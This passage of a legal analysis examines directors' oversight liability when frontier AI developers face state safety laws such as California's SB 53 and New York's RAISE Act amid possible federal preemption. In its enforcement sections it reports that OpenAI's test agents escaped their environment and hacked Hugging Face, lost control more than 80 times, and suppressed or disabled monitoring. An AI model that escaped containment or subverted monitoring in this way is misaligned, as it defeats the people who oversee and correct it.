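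Courts have looked closely at how lawyers reach their opinions. In 2021 Laster found that a law firm had contrived an opinion to give a pipeline company's owner the result it wanted, and he awarded investors about $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the next year, but on the basis of an unusually protective partnership agreement that treated reliance on advice as conclusive proof of good faith. Section 141(e) contains no such presumption, so directors relying on it must be able to show good faith themselves if the facts suggest they lacked it.

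AmerisourceBergen's directors also raised this defense, arguing that numerous legal experts had told the board that the company's controls complied with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court (2023) accepted the general rule but held that it did not protect the directors at this stage of the case. The complaint listed more than seventy warnings, including subpoenas, settlements and congressional reports, from which a court could infer that the directors no longer believed the experts' assurances. Similarly, a lawyer's opinion that was reasonable when given may no longer protect directors after courts have upheld the provision and the state has begun to enforce it.

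For a frontier developer, a useful opinion would:

- identify the exact provision and the ground on which it is invalid;
- conclude that it is invalid now, rather than that it is "vulnerable" or that Congress may replace it;
- deal with the best contrary precedents, such as the Ninth Circuit's decision upholding Oregon's drug-price reports;
- cover each state separately;
- say when counsel will look at the question again.

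The law is unsettled on how confident counsel must be. In Laster's example of acceptable conduct, the lawyers actually believe that the company is complying. A lawyer who gives a constitutional challenge a 30% chance of success thinks the law is probably valid, so it would be dangerous for directors to treat that opinion as permission to disobey the law.

Directors also can't easily use the advice in court while keeping it secret. Walmart withheld and redacted many board documents as privileged. Laster accepted that the directors had received legal reports but refused to assume that the reports were reassuring. Because the company produced no ordinary records of directors discussing what to do, he inferred that they had done little except talk to lawyers. A board that relies on counsel should therefore keep minutes of its own decision, separate from the advice. It may eventually have to give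 up privilege and disclose the opinion.

Officers have less protection than directors. Section 141(e) covers only directors, and an exculpation clause cannot protect officers against claims that belong to the company. Delaware courts recognized in 2023 that officers also have oversight duties. A chief executive who decides to ignore the RAISE Act on a lawyer's advice would have to argue good faith without relying on Section 141(e).

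### When another court finds no violation

In *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, a suit against AmerisourceBergen's directors, Laster (2022) accepted the argument that a later ruling in the company's favor should end the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected his reasoning.

In 2021, AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay more than $6 billion to settle opioid lawsuits, on top of more than $1 billion in defense costs. Its shareholders claimed that the directors ignored red flags and knowingly put profit ahead of compliance. Laster thought the complaint supported both claims. But in July 2022, after a two-month trial, a federal judge in West Virginia found that the company had complied with its duties to prevent the diversion of opioids. Laster dismissed the suit because of this finding, which he wrote "knocks the stuffing out of the plaintiffs' claim".

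The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in December 2023. It held that a judge cannot adopt another court's findings of fact when the parties reasonably dispute them. Whether the company had complied was a factual question, and the shareholders deserved a chance to prove their version. The court also objected that the West Virginia decision came six months after the shareholders filed their complaint. A judge decides whether shareholders may sue on the company's behalf by looking at the board's position on the day they file.

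Later events made the reversal look wise. In October 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the West Virginia judgment (JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit*, 2025). According to Legal Newsline, the trial judge had read both distributors' duties under the federal drug statute and West Virginia law too narrowly. If Laster's dismissal had stood, it would have rested on a finding that had since been thrown out. By then the directors and shareholders had agreed to settle for $111.25 million, payable to the company (Kessler Topaz's *AmerisourceBergen Corporation*).

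Later rulings can still matter under *Collis*. Whether AmerisourceBergen had good enough controls was a question of fact, while whether federal law preempts SB 53 is mainly a question of law. Delaware's evidence rules let judges take notice of legal rulings from other courts, and the state's Supreme Court left that power alone in *Collis*. The court also said that a later ruling could end shareholders' right to sue if that ruling bound the parties and ruled out their claims.

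A decision striking down part of the RAISE Act would therefore carry more weight than the West Virginia finding did, though how much more would depend on which court issued it. A US Supreme Court ruling on federal law would bind Delaware judges, but they could disagree with a federal trial judge in New York. No Delaware court is known to have decided what happens to a pending oversight claim when another court invalidates the law behind it.

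### Whether later preemption would defeat a claim

Later preemption could help directors by removing the violation, by casting doubt on whether they acted in bad faith or, most usefully, by reducing the company's losses.

An act of Congress might stop New York from collecting penalties for the months before the act took effect. But barring penalties would not make the earlier conduct lawful, and an act of Congress would seldom do that.

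A final ruling that the provision was unconstitutional from the start would protect directors more. As Laster wrote in *Collis*, a claim for deliberate lawbreaking depends on a business plan that violates the law. The Supreme Court reversed his use of the West Virginia findings but did not reject that premise. If the law was void, the claim would probably fail, even if the directors believed they were breaking a valid law. Shareholders could reply that bad faith depends on intention, so directors who meant to break the law were disloyal whether or not they succeeded. That argument has some moral force, but the shareholders would still need to show that the company suffered a loss.

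The ruling might also be too narrow to help, because directors who failed to monitor incident reporting in New York probably failed to monitor it in California and Illinois too.

A court judges directors' good faith by their state of mind when they acted, and later preemption would not change that. A prediction that Congress would preempt the state law does not become a legal reason for their conduct because it proves correct. A ruling that the provision was always invalid could support the directors indirectly, because it would make counsel's earlier opinion look more reasonable. A new federal statute would not, since it would replace the state law without showing that the law had ever been invalid.

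Even if shareholders could prove bad faith, they would have little to recover if the company had lost little. Suppose the developer faced $13 million in New York penalties, but Congress canceled them before the state sued. If no incident had caused harm, the company might have lost nothing except some legal fees, and it would have saved the cost of complying.

If the company did lose money, directors might ask to subtract what it had saved by breaking the law. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, would let directors offset gains from the same transaction unless public policy forbids it. A court could easily decide that savings from deliberate lawbreaking should not count. The question appears to be unsettled in Delaware for a case like this one.

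Preemption would not remove the larger losses that follow a serious incident, such as the cost of lawsuits by victims, but shareholders would still have to connect those losses to the directors. Failing to apply a safeguard promised in the safety framework might well cause a cyberattack, whereas failing to report the attack within 72 hours could make the damage worse but would not cause the attack itself.

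Even then, directors might not have to pay for the company's entire loss. After the Massey explosion, the shareholders' expert estimated that the company had lost between $900 million and $1.4 billion in value. Strine pointed out that this estimate measured the effects of the disaster, and that the claims against directors were worth much less. Shareholders would have to prove each director's state of mind, and few directors could pay such a sum. Insurers might also refuse to pay if a court found that a director had acted in bad faith, which gives directors a good reason to settle before a court decides.

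The date of the complaint also matters. If shareholders sued in May and Congress preempted the act in July, a Delaware court would ask whether the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability in May. If they sued in August, the court would take the new statute into account.

### Three boards

Suppose three developers become subject to the RAISE Act on January 1, 2027. Each is incorporated in Delaware and has more than $500 million in revenue, and all three boards think Congress will probably preempt the act within a year.

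Suppose a company registers, publishes a detailed framework and sets up a team to report incidents at any hour. It also sues to overturn the duty to publish risk summaries and pays lobbyists to support a federal ceiling on state AI rules. Strine said directors may challenge a law in these ways while their company complies with it. If the company misses a deadline despite a serious effort, the directors' good faith should still protect them.

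Shareholders could complain that the company wasted money complying with a law that Congress then displaced, but the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted loyally and on an informed basis, would protect the decision to comply. The main danger is that compliance becomes a formality, as it did at Walmart, which had what Laster called a "nice-sounding" set of policies, and at Massey, which had a safety committee. If this developer's engineers ignored the framework while its executives attacked the law in public, a court might see the developer's lawsuit challenging the law as part of a pattern of disregarding it.

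Suppose a company does everything the act requires except publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Outside counsel has advised in writing that the requirement is invalid because it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. The directors question counsel for an hour, record their reasons and decide to withhold the summaries until a court rules. The company tells New York what it is doing and asks a federal court for a declaratory judgment on the requirement.

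If New York wins, the company could owe a penalty for each omission, but the directors would probably defeat a shareholder suit because they had reason to believe they were exercising a constitutional right. Telling the state openly about the omissions helps them. The facts Strine held against Massey's leaders included evidence that the company had hidden violations from its regulators.

The defense weakens quickly if the facts change. Counsel could write a credible opinion against the requirement to publish risk summaries, the provision most open to challenge, but would struggle to write one against the registration requirement. If emails showed that the directors wanted to avoid embarrassing test results and asked for an opinion afterward, a court could doubt that they relied on it. If the opinion said only that Congress was likely to act, it would not address whether the company had to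 publish the summaries. If a court refused to block the provision, the board would have to reconsider its position by its next meeting. Since these directors could have complied while suing, they are taking a personal risk for a fairly small benefit.

A board might never discuss the act because its directors have read about preemption in the news and assume the law will disappear. The board would have no committee for frontier compliance, receive no reports on it and never mention it in its minutes. A shareholder who inspected those minutes could ask a court to infer that the board had made no effort, as the shareholder in the Blue Bell case did.

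Expecting preemption would be a poor defense for this board. If the directors never discussed it, no record shows that they relied on it. If they discussed it and chose to delay compliance, they would be admitting a deliberate violation, which is a worse claim to face. Their best argument is that they were careless, because most charters protect directors from damages for carelessness. A court might accept that a busy board misjudged a new law, though that would be hard to believe of a company whose main product is a frontier model.

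If the company's lawyers registered on time and reported every incident without being asked, the company would have complied and lost nothing. These directors would still have neglected their duty, but shareholders would have little to sue over. The board would only learn whether the lawyers had done this after something went wrong.

### Companies chartered in Texas or Nevada

The state that chartered a company generally sets its directors' duties, even if the company broke New York law. Several major AI developers have Delaware charters, but some companies have moved to states that make it harder to sue directors. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

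Nevada's statute protects directors from damages unless their breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. This protection applies to every company that does not opt out, whereas Delaware companies need a charter clause to get comparable protection. In 2020 the Nevada Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they knew their conduct was wrongful, and that gross negligence is not enough.

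Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for companies listed on a stock exchange and others that opt in. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith and obeyed the law. Shareholders must rebut that presumption and show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A listed company may also require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. That could mean a $3 billion stake in a company worth $100 billion, whereas a single share can be enough in Delaware.

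These rules would help the silent board most. Its shareholders would have to persuade a court that leaving the company without a monitoring system was intentional misconduct, and a Texas or Nevada judge might be less willing than a Delaware judge to infer that from minutes that record no discussion of compliance. Neither state protects directors who knowingly break the law. A board that decided to ignore the RAISE Act until Congress acted would still be exposed if someone with enough shares wanted to sue. The reasoned legal opinion would matter in both states, as in Delaware, because it bears on what directors knew. These rules have not been tested on a disputed AI statute in either state.

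### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Public benefit status does not relax the duty to obey the law, because the rest of Delaware's corporation statute still applies, including the rule that corporations may conduct only lawful business.

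Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than other directors to go beyond what the law requires. An ordinary company's board can defend a costly safety program as good for the business in the long run, but a public benefit corporation's directors can also defend it as part of the company's purpose. For example, if a court blocked New York's framework rules, they could keep following them and say openly that public safety was the reason.

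A director might cite that purpose to justify disobedience, perhaps arguing that publishing a risk summary would teach criminals how to misuse a model. The argument would be weak because both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact information to protect public safety.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation generally need at least 2% of its shares to sue over a failure to balance these interests. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. This threshold probably does not apply to an ordinary oversight claim, so a small shareholder could still sue directors who knowingly let the company ignore a state frontier law.

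## How states have enforced and how developers have behaved during the dispute

In 2026, California sued OpenAI, New York opened a registration portal and hired enforcement staff, and OpenAI itself asked California to make SB 53 stricter. These events give little support to directors who might argue for delaying compliance with SB 53 or the RAISE Act because everyone treats the state laws as suspended until the federal government decides whether to preempt them. However, there is less evidence of enforcement under SB 53 itself. California had apparently not collected any penalty under the act by early December, and its suit against OpenAI relies mainly on older, more general laws.

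### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's published framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI seemed to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, it broke a promise that SB 53 had made legally binding.

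OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

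Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

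The ambiguity is a weak excuse because OpenAI could have clarified the framework's wording before releasing the model. Still, the state would struggle to win a penalty if OpenAI's reading was plausible and the company had followed it consistently.

OpenAI defended itself by saying it had complied with SB 53. It did not argue that the law was invalid or would soon cease to apply, even though President Trump's order against state AI laws was by then two months old. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's AI safety laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state's usual one-year limit for penalties applies, the attorney general has until early February 2027 to sue over the release, so his silence does not mean he has dropped the matter.

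### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that his office was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws.

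California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests.

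The complaint's caption cites two California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim that a practice is unlawful can rest on a violation of another statute. SB 53 could therefore still play a part in the case, but Bonta did not present the suit as an SB 53 case.

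One likely reason is that the attack exposed a gap in SB 53. The attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the loss of control did not count as a critical safety incident.

The allegations about broken policies and misleading statements are closer to what SB 53 prohibits. But to win under the act, Bonta would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither.

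The penalties also differ. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It would take 400 such violations to equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

Courts can count many violations in a case about misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, a remedy that SB 53 does not mention.

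### Incidents that SB 53 may not reach

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report any of them to the state if nobody was hurt and none met the act's separate test for deceptive models. The RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions, so New York might not require reports of most similar incidents after January 1 either.

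Another episode is closer to what SB 53's incident rule covers. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Deceptive subversion of monitoring is the only kind of incident that SB 53 covers even without harm, but it is unclear whether the agents' behavior met the act's other conditions. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders may not know whether OpenAI filed one.

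### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out his company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

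Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas in his investigation with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on either account.

In the statement, Pusateri did not claim that federal policy protected OpenAI from California law. OpenAI could still argue preemption in court, but it would have trouble finding a federal statute that displaces California's general law on business practices. The 2026 House proposals would leave such laws in place.

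The suit is therefore good evidence that the federal campaign has not stopped California from pursuing a frontier developer over safety. It is weaker evidence that California will enforce SB 53, because Bonta sued under other laws that would probably survive even if Congress preempted SB 53. He may have wanted to avoid a fight over preemption, but the gap in SB 53 is enough to explain his choice.

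### New York gets ready to enforce the RAISE Act

New York opened its RAISE Act registration portal on November 10, 52 days before the deadline. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and that hiring was underway. The unit will also help other investigators in James's office and develop policy proposals.

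EconoTimes does not name any company that had registered by November 18. Even if none had, that would be little evidence of noncompliance, because companies may register at any time before January 1. If a developer that clearly meets the thresholds is still missing from the register in January, that will be much stronger evidence.

In September, DIGIT, the office that collects the registrations, appointed Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director to oversee the act's rollout. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that more full-time staff would join him in the following weeks and months, and that officials with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on it. Both DIGIT and the ASSET Unit may still be short of staff in January, but James will have years to sue over violations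 from the first few months.

The state may also learn of an incident that a developer fails to report. The RAISE Act lets members of the public tell DIGIT about suspected critical safety incidents, and the victim of an attack may know about it before the developer does. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control in July from Hugging Face. In September, James's office also publicized a whistleblower portal for tech workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports. The portal does not protect workers from retaliation, and neither does the RAISE Act.

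The White House responded to New York's September announcements by arguing that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The official Spangler quotes did not claim that the RAISE Act was already invalid. Governor Hochul said she would look for ways to strengthen the act, possibly by examining safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

### What developers publish and what they lobby for

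Large developers have generally argued for national rules, but several have publicly accepted SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Governor Newsom signed it, though it said it would prefer federal regulation. In December 2025, shortly before the act took effect, the company published a framework for complying with it.

OpenAI changed its position more than Anthropic did. It had long wanted a national framework that would override state rules, according to PYMNTS. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed a compromise in which California would treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or joined a similar program, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI had signed.

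SB 53's option to follow a federal standard covers only incident reports. By February, OpenAI was saying publicly that it complied with the act.

On August 21, 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

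OpenAI still wanted a national system. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026) describes its plan as a set of "compatible" state laws that could eventually become the basis for federal rules. The company has called this "reverse federalism", according to Kim Dong-hyun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Kim also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated heavily to Leading the Future, a political group that wants federal rules to replace differing state ones. His donation is a reason not to treat OpenAI's support for SB 53 as support for permanent state authority, though it does not prove what the company wants now.

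In September, OpenAI backed four more California bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bills covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening for biological threats.

| Date | OpenAI's public position | What it implies about state law |
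|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California should accept federal or European safety commitments as compliance | State duties should give way to equivalent commitments |
| February 2026 | It complies with SB 53 | The act applies to OpenAI |
| August 2026 | California should extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation | The state should regulate more, as a step toward national rules |
| September 2026 | California should pass four more AI bills, and Congress should set mandatory rules | State and federal regulation can develop together |

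The change may also have been self-interested. OpenAI was under intense criticism after the attack, and it had already promised to adopt many of the safeguards it was asking the state to require. Such a law would cost OpenAI relatively little and would make its competitors take similar steps. Whatever its motives, the company was not lobbying as if it thought SB 53 would have no effect.

xAI has been more willing to fight state AI laws. On December 29, 2025, three days before California's training data law took effect, it sued to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It later sued over Colorado's AI law and Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools. But xAI asked judges to block these laws, which is different from assuming that the president's policy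 had already suspended them. It is not known to have challenged SB 53.

These examples come from companies that chose to explain themselves in public, and a developer quietly ignoring a state law would have no reason to announce it. Public statements also do not prove compliance, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. The examples do show that developers have contested state AI laws by lobbying, arguing about what the laws mean and going to court, all of which a company can do while complying.

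### What the public record shows about directors

Bonta's newsletter said that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A shareholder suing OpenAI's directors would probably quote the phrase, but it means less in the newsletter than it would in a Delaware court, because Bonta was writing about the company as a whole rather than its directors.

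The complaint is more cautious than the newsletter. It alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If employees missed the signs, the directors could not have ignored them. The shareholder might then argue that the board had no system for learning about such problems, but would have to support that with board records. California Attorney General Bonta's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards. That accusation is also about the company rather than its directors, and engineers may know things that nobody tells the board.

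OpenAI also has an internal committee that could weaken a claim that nobody oversaw safety. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which is based on a Politico report, OpenAI signed a binding agreement when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025 that required the committee to review each model's safety and security. If the committee met regularly and reported to the directors, the directors could show that they had tried to oversee safety. But its minutes might also show that directors had heard about earlier losses of control. A shareholder would want to know how many of the 80 or more incidents the committee discussed, and what it did about them.

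The evidence on directors' knowledge becomes much stronger after September 2026, because a board would almost certainly hear about a formal investigation, a subpoena and a suit by the state's attorney general. Directors who did nothing to improve testing after November 16 could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. But that would not prove that they had acted in bad faith before the July attack, and the suit would not prove that they knew of an SB 53 violation, since Bonta did not present it as a case about the act.

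The same distinction applies to New York. The RAISE Act, the registration portal and the ASSET Unit are public, so a large developer's lawyers have no good excuse for missing the January deadline. A presentation or memo telling its directors about the deadline would be better evidence that they knew of it.

A registration statement for a public stock offering could link directors to the state laws more directly. A majority of the board must sign it, and directors can be personally liable for material misstatements in it. If the statement warned investors that the RAISE Act applied to the company and that Congress might preempt it, the directors who signed would struggle to claim they had never heard of the act. But the warning would not show that they had set up a system to monitor compliance.

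The other is a board committee's charter, which describes the committee's responsibilities. A charter that assigned SB 53 and the RAISE Act to a safety or audit committee would show that the board considered compliance part of its own job. It would also give a shareholder a simple standard to check against the minutes. If the charter required quarterly reports on frontier safety and the committee had received only one in two years, the charter would count against the directors. General wording about "regulatory risk" would show less, though the committee could still have monitored the state laws closely.

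Public statements could also undercut directors whose defense is that they doubted SB 53 was valid. If a company has told reporters that it complies with SB 53 and has asked the legislature to extend it, its directors would have a much harder time persuading a court that they sincerely believed the whole act did not bind the company. They could still rely on counsel's opinion against a single provision.

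## What boards would still have to oversee if the state laws were displaced

If Congress displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, directors would keep their oversight duty, because it comes from the general corporate law of Delaware or another state, which none of the federal proposals would change. But directors would have to monitor different legal obligations, and possibly more of them.

### Under a federal floor

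A federal floor would change board oversight the least. The SAFE AI Act that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs outlined in November 2026 would leave stronger state rules in force, as would the revised FRONTIER provisions. A board would still need every report it needs today, plus reports on the federal rules. If the federal act also required developers to follow their own frameworks, as the state laws do, California, New York and the federal government could each seek a penalty when a developer skipped a safeguard promised in its framework.

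### Under a federal ceiling

If Congress set a federal ceiling, directors would have to monitor compliance with a federal statute instead of state laws. This would not weaken a shareholder's oversight claim, since the leading Delaware decisions all concerned federal rules.

The FRONTIER Act would also give directors more reports of problems. Under the House text, the annual auditor would have to describe any material deviation from the company's framework and assess the company's internal controls. At developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the licensed organization that assesses safeguards would have to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. SB 53 requires no comparable document. Directors who let the same weakness appear in two reports without acting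 would have ignored a red flag that the government also knew about.

The federal duty to have a framework would begin a year after enactment. The bill sets no delay for transparency reports, or for telling law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so those duties would apply immediately. A board that dropped frontier safety from its agenda when the bill passed would stop monitoring duties that already applied.

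The Senate negotiators' version, as Stan describes it, includes a duty of care. Directors would find compliance with that duty harder to monitor than compliance with a 72-hour deadline, because they would need to know whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, which they cannot learn from a list of filings.

### Under a bar with no replacement

Only a bare moratorium would remove the state duties without replacing them. Safety frameworks would then be voluntary again. Directors would be in much the same position as SolarWinds' directors, facing a risk central to the business with no statute on how to manage it. A shareholder who accused them of neglecting frontier safety would probably lose unless some other law applied.

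SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive because it regulates how companies treat employees rather than how they build models. But a developer would argue that it is an AI law because it applies only to frontier AI companies. General employment law would be less exposed to preemption. California's labor code protects employees who report suspected violations of law, which helps less if no AI safety law is enforceable. New York's general whistleblower statute also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

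| | Bar with no replacement (2025 House text) | Ceiling (FRONTIER Act) | Floor (November 2026 outlines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | State duty unenforceable | Federal duty replaces it after a year | Stronger state duties survive alongside federal ones |
| Incident reporting | State duty unenforceable | Federal 72-hour rule replaces it once Commerce opens a reporting channel | Stronger state duties survive alongside federal ones |
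| Transparency reports | State duty unenforceable | Federal duty replaces it immediately | Stronger state duties survive alongside federal ones |
| Whistleblower protection | General employment law survives; SB 53's protections uncertain | SB 53's ban on retaliation probably survives; no federal protection | SB 53's protections survive; federal protection depends on the final text |

The ceiling column would look different under the June draft, which included federal whistleblower protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this protection covered independent contractors as well as employees. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike California and Illinois law, did not require developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If the draft had also displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules, directors would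 have lost the quarterly disclosures those rules guarantee them.

### Consumer protection and the nonprofits' suit

Preemption proposals usually exempt general laws, though the wording varies. The 2025 House clause exempted those that treated AI like comparable technology. The FRONTIER Act would exempt those that "do not target artificial intelligence developers."

States already use such laws against AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated but separate suits announced on October 14 by the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law. None of these nine states has a frontier AI law like SB 53, so preempting frontier AI laws would leave their cases largely unaffected.

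A ban on deceiving customers is specific enough for a board to monitor, because the company's own statements set the standard. If a company advertises that it tests every model for a certain danger, directors can ask whether it does. Bans on "unfair" practices are much less specific, so they are harder for directors to monitor.

A suit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, shows how broadly a general law might apply to AI companies. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The complaint begins with OpenAI's loss of control of its agents in July, then lists other incidents involving AI agents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report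 to the Philadelphia police.

The four nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems) and the development of superintelligence. SB 53 prohibits neither of these, so if the plaintiffs won, California's general business law would restrict developers far more than its frontier AI law does.

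The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that the challenged practice cost them money or property. The defendants can also argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The FRONTIER Act would probably not end the suit, because the suit doesn't seek disclosures, audits or incident reports, the three subjects the bill bars states from regulating. The bill makes the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not extend that restriction to state courts. The companies could still argue that a state judge's order to stop building AI models would obstruct Congress's plan. A moratorium like the 2025 one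 would give them a better defense, because they could argue that such an order regulates AI models even if it rests on a general law.

The suit adds little to an oversight claim for now. Its complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophic harm, which a shareholder could use to show that the company's leaders knew of the danger. But knowing that a product is dangerous is different from knowing that it is illegal, and no court has held that the Unfair Competition Law forbids building advanced AI. An injunction against the company would strengthen the claim by specifying exactly what directors must oversee, much as Walmart's settlement with the DEA did.

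### Public nuisance

California's suit against OpenAI also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's rights. The June 2026 draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, and the FRONTIER Act's exception for general laws should cover nuisance claims. Under the 2025 moratorium, a court would have had to decide whether a nuisance claim over model testing treated AI like comparable technology.

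Nuisance liability can cost a company a lot but gives directors little guidance in advance. Governments relied heavily on nuisance claims in the opioid litigation, but the shareholders who sued AmerisourceBergen's directors cited the more definite federal rules on suspicious orders. After a bare moratorium, a frontier developer's shareholders would have no such rule to cite. Nuisance suits could still serve as red flags, especially if several governments complained about the same testing practice.

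### Securities law

Federal securities law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of securities, including shares in private companies. A ban on state AI laws would not affect it.

No statute had required SolarWinds to adopt the security practices it described on its website, but it could still face liability for describing them falsely. The oversight suit against its directors failed, but investors who said the website statement was misleading obtained a $26 million settlement. In 2024 a federal judge also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursue fraud claims over the same statement, while dismissing most of the rest of its case. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

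Securities law is specific enough to support an oversight claim about what a company tells investors, but it is a poor basis for a claim about safety itself. A developer that warned investors that its agents sometimes escape their test environments could satisfy the disclosure rules without fixing the problem. A more precise SEC rule, adopted in 2023, requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule could cover a theft of model weights, but not every loss of control over a model.

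### The framework as a public promise

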